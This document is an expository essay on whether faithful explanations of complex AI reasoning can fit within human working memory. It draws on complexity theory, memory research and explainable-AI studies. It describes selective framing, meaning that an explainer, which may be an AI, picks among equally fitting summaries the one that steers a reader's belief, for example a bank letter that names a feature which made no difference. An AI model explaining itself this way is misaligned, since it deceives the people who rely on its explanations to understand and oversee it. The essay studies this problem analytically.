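# Can faithful explanations of superhuman reasoning fit within human working memory?

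## The question, and why a short explanation must leave something out

When an AI system explains its reasoning to a person, the person usually gets a shortened version. For example, Anthropic's AI system Claude can write out a long stretch of intermediate reasoning before it answers a hard question. Anthropic tells developers that they never see this raw text, only a summary, and many models leave out even the summary by default. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Extended thinking*, a second model writes the summary, and customers pay for the full reasoning, not just the summary. Anthropic says it withholds the full reasoning to prevent misuse. It also says the summary keeps the key ideas, but customers would need the full reasoning to check that.

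Even the raw text of a language model's reasoning would be a partial account, because the model produces each word by arithmetic on billions of numbers, its weights, and the text records very little of that arithmetic. Suzuki and Wang (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that the program code and weights together are a complete explanation of any model whose developers publish the weights. By their calculation, a small model with seven billion weights, at eight bits per weight, comes to 56 billion bits, while someone who read English prose day and night for a year would take in about 4 billion. Reading the explanation of one small model would therefore take fourteen years and leave the reader with no understanding of it.

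Any explanation that a person can use is far smaller than the thing it explains. The question is whether such an explanation can still be faithful to reasoning that people could not do themselves, and how anyone would find out if it were not. Besides the problem of omission, many short descriptions usually match a complex model's behaviour about equally well, so whoever chooses among them can choose the most persuasive.

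### Terms, and a bank that gives the wrong reason

A *summary* is a compressed explanation of a model or an argument, short enough for a person to follow. The *explainer* is the person, company or AI that chooses the summary. The *reader* is the person who has to understand, trust or act on it. The reader is limited by *working memory*, the store in which people keep and manipulate information during a task. It holds only a few items at once, although practice lets people treat a familiar group of items as one.

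*Fidelity* is the share of tested inputs on which a summary gives the same output as the model it describes. A summary is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output, which is a stronger requirement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the same distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the steps inside the model. For example, two programs that sort lists by different methods always return the same sorted list, so each describes the other with perfect fidelity but not faithfully.

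Lending is a simple example. An American lender that turns down an application must disclose its principal reasons. *Regulation B*, a guide to the rule by the compliance firm Bankers Compliance, reports that the rule treats disclosing more than four reasons as unlikely to help the applicant. The applicant therefore gets a very short summary of what the lender's model computed.

Suppose a bank's model refuses every applicant from one new housing estate and uses no other information. Everyone on the estate moved in within the past year, and no other applicant has moved so recently. The bank tells refused applicants by letter that they haven't lived at their address long enough. This explanation has 100 per cent fidelity, because it matches the model's decision on every applicant in the bank's records, but it gives the wrong reason for every refusal. An applicant who stays on the estate for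 a year and applies again, as the letter seems to suggest, will be refused again.

The bank's records don't distinguish x₁ from x₂. Statisticians call this *underspecification*, which means that training data and tests don't distinguish between solutions that behave differently on other inputs. A *stress test* uses inputs chosen to separate such solutions. Here, one invented application from a person who has lived on the estate for two years would be enough.

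Models with hundreds of features have many more ties of this kind. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models, or all summaries, whose error is within a stated tolerance of the best one's. If the best summary is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs and the tolerance is one percentage point, every summary that is wrong on 11 per cent or fewer belongs to the set. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Selective framing* means choosing, among summaries that fit equally well, the one that produces the belief the explainer wants. A bank that knew about the estate but preferred to write about length of residence would be framing selectively. A bank whose software happened to pick x₂ would send the same letter without any such intention, and the applicant could not tell the two banks apart. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu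 (2026) bases a taxonomy of misleading AI explanations on this difference between unintentional and intentional deception.

### Kolmogorov complexity

In the bank's case, a better summary, "lives on the estate", was as short as "moved recently". To show that some models have no accurate short summary, we need a measure of how much something can be compressed. One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a string of symbols x and then stops.

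Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, start with a string of 10,000 ones. A one-line loop prints it, so its complexity is tiny. The digits of π look random, but a short program can print as many of them as one likes, so they too contain very little information in this sense. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses, however, almost certainly cannot be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself.

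A counting argument proves that most strings can hardly be compressed. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string. Since there are 2^n strings of n bits, programs shorter than n − 10 bits can print fewer than 1 in 1,024 of them.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Putting a compiler in front of a Java program turns it into a Lisp program, so the complexity of any string in Lisp exceeds its complexity in Java by at most the length of that compiler. No program can compute K(x) for every x. Compression software such as gzip gives an upper estimate, but in general nobody can tell how far it is above the true value. Kolmogorov complexity can therefore be used in proofs, but not as a test to run on a given explanation.

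The definition extends from strings to models. For a model f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input.

### The error of the best short explanation

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second, simpler model g that stands in for f. Fix a budget of k bits. At most 2^(k+1) − 1 different functions have programs that fit within it. Rao's error curve gives, for each budget, the error of the best of them:

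ε(k) = the smallest error(f, g) over all g with K(g) ≤ k

The error can be the average disagreement between f and g over the inputs that occur, or the largest disagreement on any input. In both cases the curve never rises as k grows, because every explanation that fits a smaller budget also fits a larger one. It reaches zero by the time k equals K(f), because the model's own shortest program then fits the budget.

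Rao's complexity gap theorem applies to the left of that point. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, g and f give different outputs on at least one input. To prove this, suppose that g agreed with f on every input. Then the short program for g would also be a program for f, shorter than the shortest one that exists, which is a contradiction.

The theorem guarantees only that the summary is wrong on at least one input. It allows a summary a thousand times shorter than its model to be wrong on half of all cases, or on just one that nobody will ever meet. Rao's further claim, that the average error stays above zero for every budget below K(f), is too strong. If all of a model's complicated behaviour lies on inputs that never occur, a short program that copies the model on the remaining inputs has an average error of zero. Similarly, the bank's letter scored perfectly on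 the records because the applicants who would have exposed its error had not applied yet.

Rao's comparison of local and global explanations is more encouraging. A local explanation only has to match the model near one particular input. Any global explanation also works locally, so the best local explanation of a given length is never worse there, and a local explanation can be much shorter. Rao considers models whose outputs for two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. To approximate such a model everywhere to within an error δ, Rao divides the input space into small cells and stores one value per cell. The number of cells grows like (L/δ)^d, where d is the number of input features. Ten features with ten divisions each require ten billion stored values. Within a distance of δ/L from a single input, one stored value is enough.

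Rao also claims a similar saving for larger neighbourhoods, but the proof lets a short program return the right value for every cell without counting the storage those values need, so only the result for small neighbourhoods stands. That result still explains why "why did the model refuse this applicant?" can have a short and accurate answer when "how does the model decide?" has none. Such answers can mislead, because the single stored value can be badly off a little way outside its neighbourhood, and an applicant who reads a reason for one refusal will naturally take it for the bank's general rule.

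### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang also consider how well the AI performs, which Rao does not. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold together: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well there, its explanation is short enough for a person to interpret, and the explanation is completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program, the interpreter, can calculate from it the probability that the AI gives to any output, as precisely as one likes. In the vocabulary above, this is perfect fidelity on all possible inputs. Under this definition the explanation need not match the AI's inner workings, although Suzuki and Wang note that the definition can cover them if the AI's internal states are counted as part of its output.

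Take one input x and one output y. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the AI gives to y when it receives x. The quantity −log₂ Q(y | x) is the log-perplexity, a standard score for language models. It is low when the AI expected y and high when y came as a surprise. Let ℓ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on x, and let C(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that prints y when it has x to work from. Then

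−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where c is a fixed constant. In words, the log-perplexity plus the length of the explanation is at least the complexity of the output given the input, up to small terms. The same relation holds on average over all the inputs and outputs that the AI meets.

This is because a faithful explanation can serve as part of a program. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the probability the AI gives each possible output for x. Identifying y among those outputs then takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) more bits, which is fewer the more probable the AI rated y. The explanation and these extra bits together form a program that prints y from x, and by definition no such program is shorter than C(y | x). The term 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

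Suppose the right answer to a question has a complexity of 1,000 bits given the question, and the AI gives it a probability of 2^−100, which is high for a text of that length. The log-perplexity is then 100 bits, and a completely faithful explanation must have about 880 bits, ignoring the constant. That is about 126 characters of plain text at seven bits per character.

A sentence of 126 characters is easy for anyone to follow, and the example points to a weakness in the result. A program can always print an output by containing it, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the length of y. For a system that answers yes or no, the right-hand side is only a few bits and the inequality rules out nothing. Suzuki and Wang add that an explanation of the whole system must be at least as long as the longest explanation for any one input, up to a constant, but that minimum is still no more than the length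 of one output.

The bound grows only when we apply the same reasoning to many outputs together. Suppose that no program shorter than 900,000 bits can reproduce the answers to a million yes-or-no questions from the questions, and that an AI's log-perplexity over the whole list is 100,000 bits. A complete explanation of that AI needs roughly 800,000 bits. By comparison, the world record for reciting π from memory, which Suzuki and Wang mention, is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. So the four-way conflict is real for a system as a whole, provided that its answers follow no short rule and the AI still predicts them well. Random noise does not meet the second condition, because an AI that forecasts coin tosses has a log-perplexity as high as the complexity of the tosses, and "heads or tails, with equal chances" explains it completely.

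### What the results leave open

Both results concern explanations that match the model everywhere. Neither gives a limit on how much a good partial explanation has to leave out, which is what matters to a person who can't get a complete one. Suzuki and Wang list finding such a limit as future work. They advise explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that are important for the application, rather than aiming for complete faithfulness, and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will stay incomplete. That seems right, but someone has to decide which parts are important, and in many cases it will be the company that built the system or the AI itself.

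The constant c is the same for every AI and every input, but it depends on the interpreter, and the proof sets no limit on how much the interpreter may contain. If it contains a chemistry textbook, an explanation can refer to a reaction by name. If it contains the AI's own weights, a single character is a completely faithful explanation, and c becomes hugely negative to compensate. For a human reader, the interpreter corresponds to everything the person already knows, which the inequality doesn't count toward the explanation's length. A specialist may therefore need a far shorter explanation of the same model than a newcomer does, and teaching can turn a newcomer into a specialist. Because the length needed depends on the reader, no fixed number of bits separates systems that can be explained from those that can't.

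The comparison with a human reader also fails in the other direction, because an interpreter in this theory has unlimited memory and time. As Suzuki and Wang say, shortness is necessary for understanding, but it is far from sufficient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

Mathematics shows how much the missing time limit matters. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a program can go through all possible texts, from the shortest upwards, and print the first one that the checker accepts as a proof of the given statement. This program consists of the checker and a few extra lines, and it is equally short for deep and trivial theorems. Every provable statement x therefore has a proof y for which C(y | x) stays below one fixed constant, and the inequality requires almost no explanation. An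 AI system may print a different, more complicated proof, but getting from a provable statement to some proof of it is not complex by this measure.

The search program is useless because it takes too long to run. The number of candidate texts doubles with every additional bit, so finding a proof of only 1,000 bits could take about 2^1000 attempts. The program for the digits of π is a milder example, since it is short and most of the work lies in running it. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on computing time to future work, and they note that modern AI models reuse the same weights many times, which makes their computing time even larger than their size. For mathematical reasoning, the limit on computing time is the one that matters, because a person who wants to follow a superhuman proof needs a route with a feasible number of steps, and Kolmogorov complexity does not measure steps. The person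 can also give up on following the proof and rely on a *certificate*, a record such as a formal proof that a computer can check without anyone understanding it.

### When leaving things out is honest

If every usable explanation omits something, omission alone does not make an explanation dishonest. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) compares explanations of AI with idealisations, which are distortions that scientists have long introduced on purpose. The ideal gas law treats the particles of a gas as if they did not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists can account for them by adding successive correction terms, which shrink towards zero. At high pressure the interactions matter, and physicists use other laws. Similarly, London's Tube map straightens the lines and rearranges the tunnels.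 This does no harm to someone who wants to know where to change trains, but it could badly mislead someone judging a walking distance.

Sullivan compares these with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the national health institute RIVM treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the institute later removed the simplification. The gas law and the nitrogen model both contain falsehoods. Sullivan distinguishes them using the philosopher Michael Strevens's rule that a good idealisation keeps whatever makes a difference to the result and distorts only what makes none. The distance that road pollution travels did make a difference in the Netherlands, because people were using the model to decide who was responsible.

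Philosophers disagree about how well existing methods for explaining AI meet this standard. Many of these methods fit a simple model to a complex one and use the simple model to explain the complex one. Critics object that this is rationalisation after the fact, because the simple model works in a completely different way and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that idealised models in science also misrepresent their subjects but still give real understanding of them. Sullivan accepts the comparison but is less reassured by it. She applies Strevens's rule to two leading families of methods, those that score the importance of each input feature and those that look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, and finds that failures are common. Fleisher's reply does show that a simplified explanation need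 not mislead, but whether a particular one does depends on what the reader wants to know. The bank's letter plainly fails the test, because it names a feature that made no difference and leaves out the only one that did.

People also select when they explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on a survey of more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and concluded that people rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event and instead pick one or two causes from a possibly endless number. They also tend to ask contrastive questions: why this happened rather than a particular alternative. This gives an explainer a legitimate reason to be brief. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her and accepted her colleague needs to hear only the differences between the two applications that affected the decision. But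 Miller also finds that cognitive biases influence which causes people select. An explainer who knows those biases, or who chooses the comparison, has considerable power to steer the listener's conclusions.

A reader who receives a short explanation of something too complex to follow can ask what the explainer left out, how many other summaries fitted as well, who chose this one, and what the reader would have got wrong by believing it. In the bank example, the letter left out the estate. Any trait that the residents shared and other applicants lacked would have fitted the records equally well. The bank chose among them, and the applicant wrongly concluded that waiting a year would help. These answers are easy to give because the example has two features and its author knows how the model works, whereas a reader facing a real system has only the explanation.

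## How many interacting variables a person can hold in mind

A single reason could have explained every refusal in the bank's case, because the model used only one feature. Most models combine many features, and the effect of one often depends on the values of others. A reader then has to consider several values together, because considering each one separately would not explain the model's behaviour. People seem able to do this for about four variables when the material is unfamiliar.

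### Graphs with two to five variables

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain (2005) tested 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting the kind of data used. Each problem paired a bar graph of made-up data on an everyday topic, such as which cakes people like, with an incomplete written description. Participants completed the description to match the graph, then rated their confidence. Every variable had only two values (a cake was fresh or frozen, chocolate or carrot), which kept the problems simple apart from the number of variables.

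The descriptions were about interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose people score fresh chocolate cake 8 and frozen chocolate cake 6, but fresh carrot cake 7 and frozen carrot cake 2. Freshness adds 2 points for chocolate cake and 5 for carrot cake, and the 3-point difference between those effects is a two-way interaction. If that interaction is 3 points for iced cakes and 2 for plain ones, the 1-point difference is a three-way interaction. A four-way interaction compares two three-way interactions, say for rich and low-fat cakes, and a five-way interaction compares two four-way ones. Each new variable doubles the number of bars, from 4 for two variables to 32 for five.

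Interactions suit this purpose because finding one requires looking at all the variables. A reader who averages over the icing gets a two-way interaction of 2.5 points, the same figure they would get if icing made no difference.

Problems with more variables usually also have more to read. To separate these effects, Halford and colleagues compared one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions that used the same eight bars and about as many words. They compared a four-way interaction with two three-way interactions in the same way.

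Participants were significantly slower, less accurate and less confident on four-way interactions than on three-way ones. On five-way interactions they did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the experiment, quotes participants as saying they "kept losing information" on the harder problems. Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

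Thirty people is a small sample. Most readers also have less practice with such graphs than these participants did, so the public's limit may be lower than four. But the researchers deliberately chose problems for which nobody had a shortcut, so the result applies to new material. People can do much better with material they know well.

The limit also applies to single steps of thought. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) measures the difficulty of a step by the number of quantities it relates. "Larger than" relates two, addition relates three (two numbers and their sum), and a proportion such as a/b = c/d relates four. A recipe with thirty steps can be easy by this measure if each step relates only a few quantities. Similarly, *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* argues that when people control a complex system by adjusting one input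 after another, the total number of variables is a misleading measure of complexity, because only what they have to process in parallel adds to it. So twelve reasons that each count separately can be easier to follow than one reason with five conditions that modify each other.

### Seven items or four

The familiar claim that short-term memory holds seven items comes from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 essay *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. One of the topics it covers is memory span, the longest list a person can repeat in order after hearing it once. Typical spans were about nine for binary digits, seven for decimal digits and five for words.

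Miller noticed that the amount of information in these lists varies much more than their length. A binary digit carries one bit and a word drawn from a list of a thousand carries about ten, so nine binary digits carry nine bits and five words carry about 50. Miller therefore distinguished bits from *chunks*, groups of elements that a person has learned to treat as one unit, and proposed that the limit applies to chunks. He described a psychologist, Sidney Smith, who had practised translating groups of binary digits into single numbers (101 becomes 5, for example) and could repeat about 40 binary digits.

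People can repeat back about seven items partly because they silently rehearse and group them, as they do with a telephone number. Nelson Cowan (2001) reviewed experiments that prevented this, for example by flashing coloured squares too briefly for anyone to name them, or by making participants repeat an irrelevant word aloud. The estimates then fell to about four. *The Magical Mystery Four*, Cowan's later summary, puts the capacity of the central store at three to five meaningful items for young adults. Halford's four is a different measure, the number of variables a person can relate to one another while looking at them. The similarity between Cowan's and Halford's numbers may reflect a common limit, but the experiments don't establish that.

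Some psychologists doubt that memory has a fixed number of slots. If it did, people should remember each of two or three items as precisely as one. Paul Bays and Masud Husain (2008) found that precision in visual memory already falls when one item becomes two, as though the items shared a limited resource. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* (Uittenhove and Vergauwe, 2019) tests another proposal, that time limits capacity because people can keep only as much as they can mentally run through before it fades. Researchers who do count units also disagree. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) reports five experiments comparing Cowan's model with one by Juan Pascual-Leone that allows seven units of attention.

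*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) makes the most useful criticism for anyone who writes explanations. In two experiments, people learned lists of words and then had to recall which word belonged in a given place. They made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly gave another word from the same list and hardly ever one from outside it. They remembered the words but forgot where each one belonged. A reader of a long explanation could similarly remember that income, age and debt all mattered but attach the income threshold to debt.

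In all these theories, people can keep very little unfamiliar material in mind at once. The theories differ on whether an extra item pushes another out or makes all of them less precise. That difference affects what kind of mistake a reader makes more than whether the reader makes one.

### How experts get round the limit

William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. When the positions came from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed roughly 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner. A master sees a castled king behind its pawns as one familiar group, and random positions contain few such groups. Later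 research with many more players found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, probably because a few familiar patterns appear by chance.

Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) followed one person as he acquired this kind of skill. They trained a student of average memory and intelligence, known as S.F., for about an hour a day, three to five days a week, for more than a year and a half. A researcher read out random digits at one per second. If S.F. repeated the list correctly, the next list was one digit longer, and if he failed, it was one digit shorter. After about 230 hours of practice, he could repeat almost 80 digits, up from 7 at the start.

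S.F. was a keen runner. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile at the time, and he treated other groups of digits as ages or dates. Nearly all his groups had three or four digits. Eighty digits make at least twenty such groups, far too many to hold in mind at once, so he combined them into larger groups, with three or four items at each level. When the researchers switched from digits to consonants after three months of training, his span dropped to about six. He had learned a very good method for remembering digits, but his working memory was no larger than before.

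Ericsson and Walter Kintsch (1995) called this skill *long-term working memory*. In their account, experts file new information in long-term memory within seconds and keep only the cues for retrieving it in short-term memory. This explains why expert memory survives interruption, which chunks alone do not explain. S.F. could recall most of a session's digits at the end of the session, long after they would have vanished from a store of four items. Readers who do an unrelated task between two sentences of a story can likewise pick the story up again after a few seconds. Fernand Gobet (2000) objected that the theory describes the retrieval cues too loosely to make firm predictions, but few psychologists doubt that experts use long-term memory in roughly this way.

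The benefit depends on what the reader already knows. When steps and concepts are new, people forget more of the incoming information, activate less of the knowledge that would help and may lose track of what they were trying to do, according to the British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory*. This is a serious problem for explanations of superhuman reasoning, which may rely on concepts that no human expert has yet learned.

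### The same explanation at twelve items and at three

Suppose a hospital's AI warns that a patient is in danger and lists twelve findings to explain why. The patient has swollen ankles, breathlessness when lying flat, crackles in the lungs and enlarged neck veins. Blood tests show high creatinine, urea and potassium, and the patient passes little urine. The patient also has a fever, a high white cell count, fast breathing and low blood pressure.

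A relative who reads this list has twelve items to remember, while a doctor has three: heart failure, kidney failure and sepsis. If each finding is either present or absent, each of the doctor's chunks stands for four yes-or-no facts. The doctor can do this without a larger working memory because of years of training, which is part of the prior knowledge included in the constant of the previous section's inequality.

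Those three diagnoses are also a summary, and they leave out which signs were present. Suppose a doctor diagnoses heart failure when at least three of its four signs are present. Five combinations then fit the diagnosis (all four signs, or any one missing). If the same rule applies to the other two conditions, the doctor would give the same three diagnoses for 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 different sets of findings.

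This does no harm if the AI treats those 125 patients alike. But suppose the AI uses only potassium and ignores the other three kidney findings. "Kidney failure" is true of this patient and fits every patient who has all four findings. But the doctor will expect a warning for the next patient, who has failing kidneys and normal potassium, and the AI won't give one. The relative's full list doesn't show which finding mattered either, but it does include potassium, so a reader could ask about it.

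*Planning Following Stroke*, which applies Halford's theory to brain injury, describes this drawback of chunking in general terms. Velocity is distance divided by time, a relation among three quantities. A speedometer reduces it to the position of one needle. The driver has less to think about, but can't tell from the needle how the speed would change if the same distance took longer. To work that out, the driver has to break the chunk back into velocity, distance and time.

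### Explanations on a screen

The experiments so far used cakes, digits and chess pieces. Several studies have measured the effect of longer explanations of models directly.

Isaac Lage and colleagues (2019) gave people explanations made of if-then rules about the food or medicine of fictional aliens. The participants had to work out what a rule set would recommend, check a recommendation, or say whether a change in the facts would alter it. More complex explanations took longer to use. Newly defined concepts added the most time, followed by extra lines and then repeated terms. Effects on accuracy were weaker. Readers have to learn a newly invented term before they can hold it in mind as a single chunk, as the explainer does.

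Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran a larger series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants saw New York apartments and a model's price predictions for them. The model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. Participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But people who could see the formula were worse than those who couldn't at correcting the model when it badly overestimated the price of an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload. Although the formula was completely accurate about how the model worked, it had apparently taken up attention that people needed to notice the three bathrooms. Participants did better when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

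Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, in *COGAM* (2020), tried to measure the mental load of reading an explanation. They explained predictions of Boston house prices based on up to twelve features. A sparse linear model gave one multiplier per feature, drawn as a bar, and left some features out. A generalised additive model drew a separate curve for every feature, which is more accurate but harder to read. COGAM used curves for a few features and bars for others. The researchers counted a curve as one visual chunk plus one more for each turning point, so a line that rises, falls and rises again has three chunks.

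They calibrated this count on 305 people, who each had to memorise one of 27 explanations. Reading time rose with the number of chunks, but a straight line in its own graph added almost twice as much (on a logarithmic scale of time) as another stretch of a curve. A bar fell in between. Together with the participants' age and accuracy of recall, the counts explained 34 per cent of the variation in reading time. The number of chunks is therefore at best a rough guide to the load a chart places on its reader.

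In the main study, between 120 and 131 people saw each type of explanation. They studied the charts knowing that the charts would disappear, and then drew the relationships from memory. People took longest to study the full set of curves and remembered it worst, while the mixture did as well as the sparse model on both measures. The charts were then shown again, so participants could answer questions about how much the price would change if one feature changed without having to rely on memory. On these questions, the full curves gave the smallest errors and the sparse model the largest, partly because a person can read a price change off a curve but has to calculate it from a multiplier. Only 398 of the 1,858 people who tried to take part passed a chart-reading test, so these results are for fairly skilled readers.

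Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, treat the choice of length as an optimisation problem. Let X be all the details of a problem, T a shorter description that groups them, and Y what the reader should be able to tell from it. The information bottleneck, in its standard form, picks the T that makes

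I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y)

as small as possible, where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The first term is the complexity of the description and the second is how informative it is. In experiments with people, Sanneman and colleagues found that workload was linked to complexity and understanding to informativeness. A computer can thus produce groupings automatically that experts used to make by hand. But somebody still has to set β, the value of one bit of understanding relative to one bit of load, and to decide what Y is. In the hospital example, a Y that means "which illness does the patient have?" leads to the three diagnoses, and a Y that means "when will the AI warn?" leads to potassium.

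*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) is the most detailed recent study, and it introduces a model of human readers called CoXAM. Its 340 participants predicted the decisions of an AI that classified either wines or mushrooms by six attributes. Some participants had an explanation that gave each attribute a weight, some had a small decision tree, and some alternated between the two. Each explanation agreed with the AI in 90 per cent of cases, and guessing would have been right in half. Participants could see the explanation on some trials and had to remember it on others.

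With the tree in view, participants predicted 78.7 per cent of the mushroom decisions and 74.8 per cent of the wine decisions. From memory, they predicted 63.9 per cent of each. With weights, seeing the explanation made no significant difference. But even with the weights in view, participants predicted only 65.6 per cent of the mushroom decisions, where the attributes combine in less regular ways, so weights are not better in general. Participants found it much harder to change an attribute to reverse the AI's decision. On wine, they succeeded in 43.6 per cent of attempts with weights and 26.8 per cent with rules.

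CoXAM attributes the difference in recall to the number of facts a person must store. Each weight is one fact. A tree requires the attribute and threshold at every branching point, the destination of each branch, and the decision at every end. A full tree with two levels of questions therefore has 16 facts, while three weights are three facts. In interviews before the main study, one student made the kind of error Oberauer describes, comparing a value with 0.56, a threshold from elsewhere in the tree, when the right threshold at that point was 0.72.

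Rawshan and colleagues gave some people three weights and others six, and used trees with two or three levels. They found no significant effect of complexity, although a simple theory of memory load would predict that longer explanations do worse. The interviews suggest that readers shorten an explanation themselves when it is too long. One student ignored small contributions, and another mainly looked at a mushroom's height and width. In *CoAX*, also by Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), students who had only five attributes and no explanation still concentrated on fewer. Readers who shorten an explanation act on a second summary, whose fidelity nobody has measured, and they may not realise that they made it. In its account of the graph experiment by Halford's team, the University of Queensland (2005) warned of the same danger at work, where an overloaded person may fall back on a simplified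 version of the task and make the wrong decision.

### Paper, steps and diagrams

Writing things down is an obvious remedy for such limited memory. Experienced academics did no better than chance on the five-way interaction, but a reader with a pencil can work it out by subtracting the 32 bars in pairs, then subtracting the 16 differences in pairs, and so on until one number remains. This takes 31 subtractions, and because each involves only two numbers, anyone who learned subtraction at school can do it.

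A person who only needs the answer can therefore get past the limit of four variables by working on paper, and is then limited by time and care instead. Someone who does each subtraction correctly 99 per cent of the time will make at least one mistake in about 27 per cent of attempts at the whole calculation, but can use the written record to find and correct it. Computers also work in steps that each combine very few values, so a person with unlimited time could follow any of their calculations on paper, even one with billions of steps.

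Breaking a problem into steps helps understanding less than it helps calculation. At the end of the 31 subtractions the reader has one number, and would have to go back through the intermediate results to tell for which cakes freshness matters most. Someone also has to choose the steps, usually the explainer, who decides which quantities to combine first and what to call the results. Every step may be correct while the division into steps separates two facts the reader needed to compare, and a reader who has time to check only one branch of the argument will not notice.

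*Flexibility in data interpretation* points out that a graph can turn a relation among several data points into one visible feature, such as the steepness of a line, which readers may take in as a single unit. A table has no equivalent feature. A good diagram thus provides a chunk that the reader did not have to learn beforehand, but only for the relations its designer chose to show.

Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, tested how much that choice matters. They made bar graphs with four or six values, and each graph showed something absurd, such as a child who gets shorter with age. The two bars that revealed the absurdity were next to each other in one version and apart in the other. People looked at one graph for 15 seconds and were told to remember at least two interesting patterns. They later said whether they had noticed the absurd one. The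 table gives the share who missed it.

| What was odd | Values in the graph | Missed with bars apart | Missed with bars together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger meal has fewer calories | 4 | 54% | 24% |
| A phone battery lasts longer on video calls than on audio calls | 4 | 58% | 32% |
| A child shrinks | 6 | 46% | 13% |
| A child shrinks | 4 | 44% | 0% |

Each percentage in the first three rows is based on about 30 people, and the last row comes from a smaller, unplanned follow-up. Boger and Franconeri argue that people may be able to judge only one relation at a time, well below Halford's four. But the two experiments measure different things. A sentence told Halford's participants which comparison to make, while Boger and Franconeri's participants had to choose among the six possible pairs of four bars, and many never got to the relevant one.

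That makes the result more relevant to explanations, because a reader who doesn't understand a system can't know which comparison to look for. Boger and Franconeri recommend that designers place important values side by side and label the conclusion. They also warn that someone could use the same technique to deliberately steer people towards the wrong pattern. The two graphs in each pair contain the same numbers, so checking them against the data would not reveal which one had been arranged to hide something.

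## An epidemic forecast and recidivism scores that fit equally well for different reasons

Checking models against the data also often fails to distinguish them, because two models can match every observation so far and still make different predictions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a forecast from the first weeks of an epidemic.

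Their forecast uses the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The model has two parameters, β and D. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infected person infects per day while almost everyone is still susceptible. D is the average number of days a person stays infectious, so a fraction 1/D of the infected people recover each day. Early in the epidemic, the number of infected people therefore grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Observers can usually count infected people but not susceptible or recovered ones, so the early data determine only this difference, not β and D separately.

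Suppose the number of infected people grows by 10% per day. A model with β = 0.2 and D = 10 fits, and so does one with β = 0.6 and D = 2. On a day with 1,000 infected people, the first model predicts 200 new infections and 100 recoveries, while the second predicts 600 new infections and 500 recoveries. Both predict 1,100 infected people the next day.

They diverge when the disease begins to run out of people to infect. Let R = βD, the total number of people whom each early case infects. Infections peak when only a share 1/R of the population is still susceptible, and the share infected at that moment is

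1 − (1 + ln R)/R

| | β = 0.2, D = 10 | β = 0.6, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| People each early case infects (R) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Share infected at the peak | 15% | 1.5% |
| Share ever infected | 80% | 31% |
| Cut in transmission that stops the growth | 50% | 17% |

A health minister who asks for a one-line explanation of the case counts could hear that each patient infects two others or that each infects 1.2, and both explanations would fit the counts. A minister who believed the wrong one would prepare ten times as many hospital beds as needed, or only a tenth.

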